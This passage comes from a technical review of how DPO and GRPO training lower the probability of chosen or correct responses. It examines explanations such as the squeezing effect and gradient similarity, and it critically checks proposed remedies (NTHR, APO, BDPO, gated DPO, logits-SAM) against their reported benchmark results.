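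Replacing the rejected programs with random text of the same length did no visible harm. The 14B model reached 60.9%, the same as after more SFT on the chosen responses alone, compared with 58.2% when the rejected programs were its own mistakes. The margin probably grew so fast on the random-text pairs that the weight σ(−m) shrank before much squeezing could build up.

### Why solutions to one problem are a hard case

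Correct and incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem often share definitions, a method and many intermediate results. Penalizing the incorrect solution therefore also penalizes steps that correct solutions need.

Much of the evidence on this comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program marks each one as correct (1) or wrong (0). An answer's advantage is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability in an answer by that answer's advantage, so correct answers get a positive gradient and wrong answers a negative one. The model then writes new answers for the next round.

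If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These sum to zero, so an opening that all eight share gets no net push. Suppose a valid first step opens one of the correct answers and five of the wrong ones. The net push on it is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2. The step loses probability, even in the correct answer, because answers that began with it succeeded less often than the rest. Later in the solutions, the same tokens follow different text, so the earlier analysis of shared tokens applies.

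### Lazy likelihood displacement

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* measures how this affects correct answers. It defines lazy likelihood displacement as the case in which

log π_end(correct) < log π_start(correct) + ε

for a small ε that is zero or positive. A positive ε lets in small gains as well as losses, so what counts as lazy depends on ε and on the size of the training step.

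To isolate the effect of the negative gradients, the researchers tested one problem at a time. They had the model write eight answers, kept the problem if some were correct and others wrong, applied a single GRPO update, and measured how much the average log-probability of the correct answers changed. They then reset the model and repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero. They tested Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on MATH, and a 1.5B DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, a high school mathematics competition.

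Under ordinary GRPO, correct answers to a significant share of the AIME problems lost probability, and many in the Qwen runs barely gained any. Without negative gradients, the gains were much larger, often several times as large, though they were smaller for some problems in the 1.5B Qwen run.

This comparison favors the version without negative gradients because it measures the probability of the same correct answers that the update trained on, and an update that only raises those probabilities will raise them most. Measuring the probability of new correct answers to the same problem would better show whether the model had become more likely to solve it.

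The problems with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. In one wrong answer, the model listed all ten primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight odd primes instead of nine. GRPO penalizes every token of such an answer equally.

The proposed remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token of a wrong answer by its estimated effect on the correct answers in the group. Like CHES, the score adds up inner products between hidden embeddings, but it keeps the coefficients that CHES sets to one. The method reduces the penalty on tokens whose scores exceed a threshold. In the example about primes, high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Removing the penalty on the selected tokens raised the gains of the correct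 answers throughout, while removing it on an equal number of random tokens helped only modestly.

The researchers then trained several Qwen2.5 models on MATH and, in one run, on the harder DeepScaler dataset. The table shows the average score in percent over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| 1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
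| Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Math-1.5B, on DeepScaler | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| 3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

NTHR scored higher overall in every run, but the margins depend heavily on two small tests. The 3B model's gain comes almost entirely from one more correct answer on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and five more on AMC 2023, which has 40. With NTHR, the 3B model scored slightly lower on two of the three larger benchmarks.

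Removing all negative gradients from the Math-1.5B run lowered the average from 41.1% to 39.8%. In the single-update tests, this version had usually raised the probability of the trained correct answers more, so a larger increase for those answers did not produce a better model.

### Search agents

On-policy text can be unlikely when the model doesn't write all of its context. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* studies models that query a search engine and continue writing from the results. Training excludes the tokens in the search results, but the model's later tokens still depend on them. Because the search results differ from what the model would write, the tokens it writes next become less likely, and each further round of search lowers their probability more.

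The theorem in this work has two conditions: the wrong answers are unlikely, and their embeddings resemble those of the correct answer. The first increases a token's coefficient, and the second increases the inner product of the embeddings. The effect on the correct answer depends on these two quantities multiplied together, so the conditions are not independent causes.

Both conditions became stronger during training. The share of wrong answers whose first query retrieved the same documents as that of a correct answer rose to about 60% by step 140, which means GRPO was penalizing many good queries for mistakes that came later. The first query started out more likely than the text after the search results, but had become less likely by around step 110.

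In the training run that the researchers describe in detail, the probability of correct answers stayed nearly constant at first while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, it fell slowly while the reward kept rising. Then it dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed. In single-update tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, correct answers became less likely for more than half of the problems between steps 120 and 140.

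Squeezing does not describe this collapse well, because it would have made the predictions more peaked. Their entropy, a measure of how widely they spread over different tokens, instead rose sharply before the collapse. The similarity between wrong and correct answers better explains why the correct ones became less likely, and low probability amplified the effect.

The remedy adds a penalty when an update lowers the probability of a query or other step in an answer with a non-negative advantage. The penalty applies only to the tokens that became less likely. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for all four Qwen2.5 models tested, while the versions with the penalty kept improving. Compared with GRPO's best results before collapse, the penalty raised the average share of exact answers on seven question-answering benchmarks from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7B base model and from 31.2% to 36.0%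 for the 3B base model. A variant that protects the final answer less, to encourage further searches, raised the 3B model's share to 44.0%, so much of that model's improvement came from searching more, in addition to more stable training.

### Penalties and lost exploration

Work from 2026 has also used squeezing to explain why, after reinforcement learning, a model often solves more problems on its first attempt but gains little, or even does worse, when it gets many attempts. Researchers measure this with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

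*Anchored Policy Optimization* (APO) describes the cause as a loop. Rewards make the correct solutions the model sampled more likely, at the expense of correct solutions it did not sample. Penalties on wrong answers then shift most of the freed probability back to tokens that are already likely. Once the model no longer samples a valid solution, rewards cannot restore that solution's probability.

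The derivations sometimes penalize a wrong token's probability and sometimes its log-probability. The objective in the main text penalizes the probability, which scales the gradient by that probability, while a proof in the appendix penalizes the log-probability. Another passage in the appendix states the log-probability objective but gives the derivative of the probability objective.

The researchers argue that a penalty fades as the wrong token becomes unlikely, before valid alternatives can recover. In GRPO, however, the log-probability version of the update applies to each freshly sampled token, as shown earlier, so the penalty from a single sample does not fade. The penalty fades only on average, because the model samples the wrong token less and less often. Averaging the log-probability updates over the model's own samples multiplies each by the wrong token's probability, which gives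 the version in the main text.

Another proof shows that rewarding one token lowers the logit of every token the model did not sample. This does not establish the stated conclusion, that their probabilities also fall. For example, rewarding "ink" would make "coffee" and "water" more likely, because "tea" would lose so much probability. The conclusion holds when the rewarded token is already dominant, which is the common case in sampling.

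For wrong answers, APO penalizes the sampled token and also raises the total probability of the original model's eight most likely tokens at that position, excluding the penalized one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.7% under GRPO to 50.7% for Pass@1, and from 76.6% to 78.1% for Pass@k, with k at 16 or 256 depending on the benchmark. Without the added term, the scores were 48.9% and 76.3%, so that term accounts for most of the gain. GRPO had barely reduced this model's Pass@k, which was 77.0% before training. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO reduced Pass@k from 55.1% to 43.8%, and APO recovered only about 3 of the 11 points.

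Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, also blame squeezing, but their proof does not derive it. They lower one logit and leave the others unchanged, which follows neither gradient. Every other token must then gain in proportion to its probability. For example, lowering the logit of "ink" by 1 raises "tea" from 0.700 to 0.704, "coffee" from 0.200 to 0.201 and "water" from 0.090 to 0.091. They make a sign error and conclude that the other tokens lose probability. Squeezing actually occurs because a gradient step also raises the other logits by unequal amounts.

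Steering probability squeezing (SPS) alternates GRPO with short phases that train the model to imitate some of its own sampled answers, favoring unlikely ones. Huo and colleagues compared it with GRPO in 30 cases, covering five competition benchmarks, two Qwen2.5-Math models and three sizes of training set. On Pass@128, SPS was better in 16 cases, equal in eight and worse in six. All six worse results were with the 7B model, where SPS was better in only six cases. The imitation phases used a thousandth of the GRPO phases' learning rate, so it is unclear how they could have changed the model's predictions much.

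A more direct check, using the average log-probability of the model's greedy answers, also gave mixed results. On AIME 2024, this average rose from −124.3 to −122.4 under GRPO and stayed at −124.3 under SPS, as expected if SPS reduces concentration. On AIME 2025, the reported values for GRPO and SPS are identical.

### When negative gradients help

In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models with only the negative gradients. Their version of GRPO penalizes answers that have a negative advantage and ignores the correct ones. The table shows results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on 7,500 MATH problems. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge and reasoning.

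| Benchmark | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Negative gradients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | Pass@1 | 40.4 | 60.4 | 59.2 |
| AMC 2023 | Pass@256 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Pass@1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Pass@256 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Pass@1 | 28.1 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Pass@256 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 100.0 |

Trained with only negative gradients, the model improved almost as much on single attempts as it did under full GRPO, and it did better with many attempts. Its entropy first fell and then rose well above the original level, whereas it collapsed under GRPO. But with GSPO, a related method that weights whole answers instead of tokens, using only negative gradients lowered Pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 60.0% to 53.3%.

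It may seem odd that a model can learn to solve problems without ever receiving a reward for a correct solution. The zero average for on-policy samples explains it. For each problem,

Σ_correct π ∇log π = −Σ_wrong π ∇log π,

where the sums run over all correct and all wrong answers. Raising correct answers as often as the model writes them is therefore the same update, on average, as lowering wrong answers as often as it writes them. Both increase the total probability of a correct answer. In the example with four words, either update changes the logits by +0.070, +0.020, −0.081 and −0.009.

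Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones have different effects because groups of sampled answers are small in practice. A reward raises the probability of only the correct solutions in the group, usually at the expense of correct solutions outside it. A penalty lowers the probability of the wrong answers in the group and spreads the freed probability across the remaining answers, including correct ones that the model has not sampled. This preserves alternatives as long as the penalized tokens are likely enough to avoid squeezing.

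Yao and colleagues further argue that long training can recover good solutions that start out unlikely. Their formula for the average update can be rewritten as

average Δz_v = η p_v (A_v − Σ_u p_u A_u),

where A_v is the advantage of token v. Their simulation has a common correct token with a modest reward and a rare one with a higher reward. The common token dominates first, and the rare one eventually overtakes it. This recovery depends on the difference in reward. If both tokens simply count as correct, they have the same advantage, and the formula gives the larger increase to the one that is already more likely.

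Entropy rose both in the successful mathematics runs and before the search agents collapsed, so it does not distinguish the two cases by itself. They more likely differ in which tokens were penalized. The mathematics model wrote its entire context, so its wrong answers consisted mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability. The search agents wrote after unfamiliar text, and late in training more than half of their wrong answers began with a good query. Training search agents with negative gradients alone, with and without a penalty on those first queries, would test this explanation.

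## Updates or objective: what the remedies show about the cause

The explanations so far concern the effect of single updates. Other researchers argue that the objective itself favors models in which the chosen response has lost probability. Both can be right, because the objective determines where training can end and the updates determine how the model gets there. Several groups have tried to keep the chosen response's probability from falling by changing the loss function or the optimizer, and their results test both explanations.

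### When the KL argument applies

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derived the fall from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, on the premise that chosen responses have the same distribution as the reference model's own. For chosen responses from any distribution μ, the average of log π − log π_ref is

KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π).

The first term measures how far the reference model is from the chosen responses, and the second how far the trained model is. The average rises whenever training brings the model closer to the chosen responses. It can rise unless the first term is zero.

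SFT on the chosen responses shrinks that term. If SFT raised their average log-probability to the highest value the model can reach, no later change could increase it. At that maximum, the gradients of the chosen responses sum to zero. Every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO, so the chosen terms would cancel over the whole dataset and only the rejected terms would move the model. In this limit, the KL argument and the update-based accounts describe the same event. Developers usually stop SFT well before this point, so the chosen terms still have some effect.

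The premise also fails when the reference model writes both responses, because the rater's choice shifts the chosen ones toward better answers. The chosen and rejected responses follow the reference distribution only when taken together. Suppose the model gives two answers with equal probability and the rater always prefers the first. If we include pairs of identical answers, the first answer makes up three quarters of the chosen responses. When training moves the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the average log-probability rises by 0.12 for chosen responses and falls by 0.57 for rejected ones. The mean of the two changes is −0.22, which is the negative of the KL divergence. On-policy chosen responses can therefore gain log-probability on average, but always less than the rejected ones lose.

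### A condition on the divergence

DPO comes from an objective that rewards good responses and subtracts β times a KL divergence from the reference model. Pipano and colleagues asked what happens with other divergences. Let t be a response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. Each function f with f(1) = 0 defines a penalty, the sum of π_ref f(t) over all responses, and leads to the loss

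−log σ(β f′(t_chosen) − β f′(t_rejected)).

With f(t) = t log t, the penalty is the KL divergence and the loss is the DPO loss. The derivation also works for other functions, including nonconvex ones, if the slope f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. This condition keeps the optimal model from giving any response a probability of exactly zero.

The same loss also follows from a second objective, in which the penalty covers only responses in the dataset. There, the model can move probability to unseen responses at no cost. Suppose that a response in the data has reward r and the best unseen response has a reward r* at least as high. At the optimum, shifting a little probability between them must gain nothing, so

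f′(t) = (r − r*) / β,

which is zero or negative. For a convex f, a negative slope means that t lies below the point c where f is smallest, and Pipano and colleagues prove the same limit, t ≤ c, without assuming convexity. For the KL divergence, c is 1/e, or about 0.37, so every response in the data, chosen or rejected, loses at least 1 in log-probability. Avoiding this requires a function whose minimum is at 1 or above.

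They proved that this condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Their proof also concerns the optimal solutions of the second objective, and DPO's loss can be derived equally well from the first. In practice, DPO sometimes raises the probability of chosen responses, as it did for Mistral-7B in the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, so a value of c below 1 allows displacement without guaranteeing it.

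To test the condition, Pipano and colleagues chose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1, and called the resulting loss SquaredPO. They compared it with DPO and χPO, an earlier loss that uses a second penalty alongside the KL divergence. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred summaries from the trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to those from the original model.

| Loss | c | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
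|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

After four epochs, the win rates followed the order of c, as the theory suggests. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, only 4.21% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with nearly all under DPO. But SquaredPO did not make the summaries much better than the original model's. On AlpacaEval 2, models trained with the three losses scored within half a point of one another after one epoch.

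Pipano and colleagues point out that SquaredPO amounts to DPO with β divided by t. When the chosen response becomes less likely, its effective β grows, which they expect to pull it back toward the reference model. But the same factor applies to the rejected response, so SquaredPO's updates shrink after much smaller changes in log-probability than DPO's, which could explain the results more simply. With their β of 0.01 and an unchanged chosen response, SquaredPO reaches a margin of 2.2 once the rejected response's log-probability has dropped by just 4, while DPO would need a drop of about 220. After a drop of 6, SquaredPO's margin is 24 and the update practically vanishes. The loss also starts to push a chosen response back down once its log-probability has risen by more than 1. SquaredPO therefore keeps both responses near the reference model, which would limit displacement whatever its cause.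 A useful comparison would be DPO stopped early, at the same distance from the reference model.

### Missing normalization

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall in likelihoods to a term that cancels in the derivation of DPO. The implicit reward includes a constant for each prompt, which ensures that the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Because DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, this constant drops out of the loss. Im and colleagues argue that the loss then does nothing to keep the implied rewards properly scaled, so both responses can become less likely while unseen responses become more likely. They see this as a common cause of the problem in DPO and SimPO, even though SimPO has no reference model.

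In a language model, however, the softmax already makes all probabilities sum to one, as Im and colleagues acknowledge. Cho and colleagues described how the loss does not fix the total probability of the two responses in the pair. This explains why the probability of the good response can fall, but not why it does.

Their remedy, N-DPO, penalizes changes in that total. Because the probabilities of whole responses are tiny, N-DPO uses the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities, written p_c and p_r here, and adds

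λ [ log( (p_c + p_r) / (p_c,ref + p_r,ref) ) ]²

to a DPO loss that also divides each log-probability by response length. If both means start at 0.60 and the rejected one falls to 0.50, the penalty is zero only if the chosen one rises to 0.70.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chosen responses kept about the same likelihood during N-DPO training. But the penalty is weak at the settings used for that model (β = 3 and λ = 0.025). If the means fall from 0.60 to 0.58 for the chosen response and from 0.60 to 0.50 for the rejected one, the penalty pushes the chosen response up with only 0.24% of the force of the main loss. The stable curves are more likely due to length normalization, which changes the relative weight of the two responses, and to the different values of β and the learning rate.

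Results without the penalty support this. On AlpacaEval 2, length normalization alone came within 2 points of N-DPO's length-controlled win rate for all three models: 20.2% against 22.1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 28.5% against 29.4% for Llama and 7.3% against 8.0% for OLMo-7B. The N-DPO scores in this comparison differ from those in the main results by up to 4 points, so it's hard to say how much the penalty contributes. Adding the penalty to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate for OLMo but slightly lowered it for the other two models, which is weak support for a common cause.

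When Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score, the same loss raised the probability of chosen responses on some subsets and lowered it on others. The objective alone cannot explain this difference either, so the pairs and their gradients must also matter.

### Rewarding the chosen response directly

One direct remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, which gives DPO+NLL (the letters stand for negative log-likelihood):

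loss = −log σ(m) − α log π(chosen).

The added term pushes up the chosen response with a constant weight α, while DPO's weight, βσ(−m), shrinks as the margin m grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the added push is 20 times as strong as DPO's at the start of training and 84 times as strong at a margin of 2. Under all of the accounts, the chosen response should gain probability.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. With r_c for β(log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)), its loss is

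−log σ(m − λ max(0, −r_c)).

DPOP is the same as ordinary DPO while the chosen response is above its starting probability. When the chosen response falls below that level, its weight becomes 1 + λ times that of the rejected one. In the earlier example, with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, any λ above 0.25 would make the chosen response's probability rise instead of fall. DPOP should therefore keep the chosen response near or above its starting probability without necessarily raising it much.

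Cho and colleagues compared DPO, DPO+NLL and DPOP by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability. Under DPO+NLL and DPOP, the chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost it. DPO+NLL pushed the probability of the chosen responses toward 100% and, like DPO, moved the model far from the reference model, while DPOP kept it close.

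Both remedies behaved as predicted, but this does little to identify the cause. A strong enough push on the chosen response will raise its probability whether the fall came from squeezing, overlapping gradients or an objective that permits it. The behavior of other responses is more informative, because the chosen response's probability can recover while the wider problem remains. In a toy problem with four prompts and four answers to each, DPOP stopped the chosen answers from losing probability but still let unseen answers gain it for two of the prompts.

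### A bound on the rejected response

Bounded DPO (BDPO), which Cho and colleagues propose, limits how much the loss can gain from lowering the rejected response. It replaces the current probability of that response with a mixture:

π_mix(rejected) = λ π(rejected) + (1 − λ) π_ref(rejected).

The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, even if the rejected response's probability falls to zero. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the rejected response can therefore contribute at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further improvement must come from the chosen response.

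For a single pair, this limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. Training starts at the reference model, so if the loss never rises, the chosen response's ratio t must stay at or above λ t_rejected + 1 − λ, and therefore above 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, or 0.69 in log-probability. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so an individual chosen response can fall further.

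BDPO also changes the updates. With λ = 0.5, the chosen response's weight is (1 + 1/t_rejected) times the rejected one's. This ratio starts at 2 and reaches about 22,000 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 10, which is a small change for a long text. From then on, BDPO is close to SFT on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. Its success is therefore consistent with the gradient entanglement condition and the squeezing effect, and also with Cho and colleagues' argument about the loss.

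In the Qwen run, BDPO raised the probability of chosen responses, lowered that of rejected ones and kept the model close to the reference model. For larger training runs, the table gives scores on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, and GSM8K, a set of grade school math problems. The models tested on IFEval were trained on UltraFeedback, and those tested on GSM8K were trained on a reasoning dataset.

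| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO+NLL | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO came first in every column, but each number comes from a single run and most gaps are small. With 541 prompts, the share of prompts on which a 0.5B model follows all instructions has a standard error of about 1.7 points. DPO+NLL raised the probability of the chosen responses most in the small run but scored slightly below DPO on GSM8K.

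### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

The factor with which *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the rejected term, called a gate, targets the squeezing effect more specifically. Its formula is

g = σ(α(s − τ)),

where s measures how likely the rejected response's tokens are. The gate affects the gradient as a fixed factor, so training cannot lower the loss by manipulating it. In the sequence version, s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, τ is 0.10 and α is 50. The gate is then 0.92 for a mean of 0.15, 0.5 for a mean of 0.10 and 0.08 for a mean of 0.05. The token version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and a τ of 0.005.

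If very unlikely rejected responses cause the fall, the gate should help most where DPO's fall is steepest. In the paper's tests of four models (410 million to 7 billion parameters) on two datasets, the chosen response's log-probability rose in all eight settings with the gate, while its change under ordinary DPO ranged from −11.90 to +1.13. The paper describes the improvement as largest where the fall was steepest, but the biggest rise came from Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, where the log-probability fell by 7.33 under ordinary DPO and rose by 11.82 with the gate.

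The gate also keeps the weight σ(−m) higher for longer, but the squeezing account does not depend on this effect. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, the weight fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 training examples under DPO and by about 25% with either gate. Gating slowed the decline in seven of the eight settings. Later in training, the chosen response therefore receives a stronger push than under DPO, as well as a weaker pull from the rejected response.

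Other losses on the same model and data help separate the effect of the gate from the effect of smaller changes overall. These losses include IPO; Cal-DPO, which adds a fixed target for each response's implicit reward; and DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term on the same schedule for all pairs. The table shows changes in log-probability.

| Loss | Gap between responses | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
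|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Sequence gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Token gate | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

IPO reached the same gap as the sequence gate and avoided most of the chosen response's fall without checking for unlikely tokens. The chosen response's change was 13.07 better with the gate than with DPO, but only 2.12 better than with IPO, so much of the gate's benefit may come from widening the gap less. A small gap is not enough by itself, since DPO after SFT on both responses widened it by only 8.86 and the chosen response still fell by 12.20. Comparing the gate with an earlier DPO checkpoint that has the same gap would show how much of the benefit comes from the smaller gap and how much from checking for unlikely tokens.

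The token gate gives another reason to doubt that continued pressure on very unlikely responses is the main problem. With its settings, g can't fall below 0.44, so it removes only about half of that pressure, while the sequence gate can fall to 0.007 and remove almost all of it. If the pressure were the main problem, the sequence gate should work better, but the token gate did slightly better for the chosen response. A constant factor near 0.44 might do almost as well, just as a constant weight achieved much of the improvement in the image models that Fu and colleagues trained.

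The evidence that gates improve answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged answers to 30 prompts, and the models with gates won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time across 32 comparisons. With 30 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 9 points. The comparisons also reuse the same prompts and models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 32 independent comparisons would be.

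### Sharpness-aware training

All these remedies change the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss and changes how the optimizer computes its gradient. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small disturbance. The version in the paper, logits-SAM, disturbs only the output layer W, which contains the unembeddings:

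1. It computes the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to W.
2. It moves W a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. It computes the gradient of all weights at this point and applies it to the original weights.

To first order, this is the same as adding ρ times the norm of W's gradient to the loss. Because unlikely tokens have large gradients, the added term penalizes making rejected tokens too unlikely.

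The paper's theory uses the same setting as Ren and Sutherland's, a softmax with frozen hidden embeddings. There, a negative gradient makes the residual p − e_y grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply. SAM adds a correction proportional to the curvature matrix H, which has the entries p_i(1 − p_i) on its diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere. With the right sign, a negative gradient on token y changes the logits by

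s [ (p − e_y) − ρ′ H (p − e_y) ],

where ρ′ is a rescaled ρ. For "ink" in the earlier example, with s and ρ′ both at 1, the probability of "tea" rises from 0.700 to 0.773 instead of 0.803, and "coffee" falls to 0.161 instead of 0.139. The correction weakens the squeezing effect but does not remove it.

In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed its fall for rejected ones and kept it from rising for the most likely ones, as the theory predicts. The size of the correction in practice is harder to reconcile with the theory. The researchers recommend a ρ of about 10^−5 or 10^−4 for logits-SAM. If the hidden embedding has a length of about 45, as in OLMo-1B, a ρ of 10^−4 changes the logits by a vector of length at most 0.0045. The disturbance in the "ink" example is about 270 times larger. Unless the embeddings are far longer in the models they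 tested, the direct correction to each token's gradient is below 1%.

The table shows win rates in percent without and with logits-SAM. The first two columns compare Pythia-2.8B with its SFT version on dialogue (Anthropic-HH) and Reddit summaries (TL;DR). The other columns show benchmark scores for Mistral-7B.

| Loss | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
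| DPO | 70.5 → 72.3 | 84.2 → 89.6 | 13.1 → 13.9 | 19.0 → 23.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 65.3 → 71.9 | 91.9 → 94.4 | 8.9 → 10.6 | 19.1 → 21.1 |
| CPO | 66.6 → 70.2 | 91.0 → 93.3 | 9.0 → 13.3 | 19.2 → 21.4 |

Every score improved, but the pattern doesn't suggest that reduced displacement was the reason. SLiC-HF and CPO already reward the chosen response directly, so logits-SAM should have less displacement to prevent, yet they gained more than DPO in two of the four columns. Flatter solutions often generalize better for reasons unrelated to negative gradients, and the Mistral-7B model trained with DPO and logits-SAM reached a lower loss on held-out pairs. The choice of ρ also matters. On TL;DR, a ρ of 10^−3 left the win rate against the SFT model almost unchanged and reduced the win rate against the chosen summaries from 34.8% to 29.9%.

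The paper also repeats the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues with Gemma-2B-IT, at a learning rate where DPO did much less damage. The refusal rate on training prompts was 80.5% before training, 77.0% after DPO and 81.4% after DPO with logits-SAM. On the test set of about 65 prompts, the rate was 70.8% with DPO and 75.4% with logits-SAM, a difference of about three refusals. Combining logits-SAM with CHES filtering raised the refusal rate on training prompts to 93.2%, compared with 84.6% for filtering alone, so the two remedies don't seem to work in the same way.

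### Higher probability, worse answers

If the drop in the chosen response's probability limited DPO, the loss functions that counteract it most strongly should produce the best models. Im and colleagues compared several loss functions on three models trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
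|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO+NLL | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

DPO beat both losses that protect the chosen response, DPOP and DPO+NLL, on all three models. DPOP left two of the models about where they started and made the third worse. In DPO+NLL, the NLL term seems to have outweighed the preference signal. After DPO+NLL training, the Llama model ranked only 37.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 74.7% after DPO and 50% for random guessing. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, since its scores on an easier version of AlpacaEval differ widely between two tables in the paper (76.4% and 93.5%).

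These results seem to contradict those of Cho and colleagues, in which DPO+NLL and DPOP often did slightly better than DPO. The starting models may explain the difference. Cho and colleagues started with base models trained only with SFT on the chosen responses. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained extensively, so imitating UltraFeedback's chosen responses, which come from a mix of other models, could make their answers worse. The benchmarks also measure different things. In Im and colleagues' tests of knowledge and reasoning, DPO+NLL raised Mistral's average by 3.9 points while DPO lowered it by 2.8, and DPOP did better than DPO on all three models.

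A few tokens can account for much of the lost probability, which helps explain how DPO improves answers while making chosen responses less likely. In the Llama model trained with DPO, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in log-probability, but the token that fell most in each response typically lost about 10. Ten such tokens would lower a response's log-probability by about 100 even if all the others stayed the same. Im and colleagues suggest that these tokens dominate because the gradient is inversely proportional to a token's probability. That factor cancels for a softmax, as it does in the derivation of an exploding gradient, but unlikely tokens still have moderately larger gradients.

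N-DPO does not always reduce the fall, either. For Mistral, the average token that Im and colleagues analyzed lost 0.30 in log-probability under DPO and 0.48 under N-DPO. For OLMo, the losses were 0.16 and 0.38. N-DPO's learning rate was about three times as high for both models, which may explain the larger changes. N-DPO still produced better answers than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for both models, so its advantage there can't come from keeping those tokens more likely.
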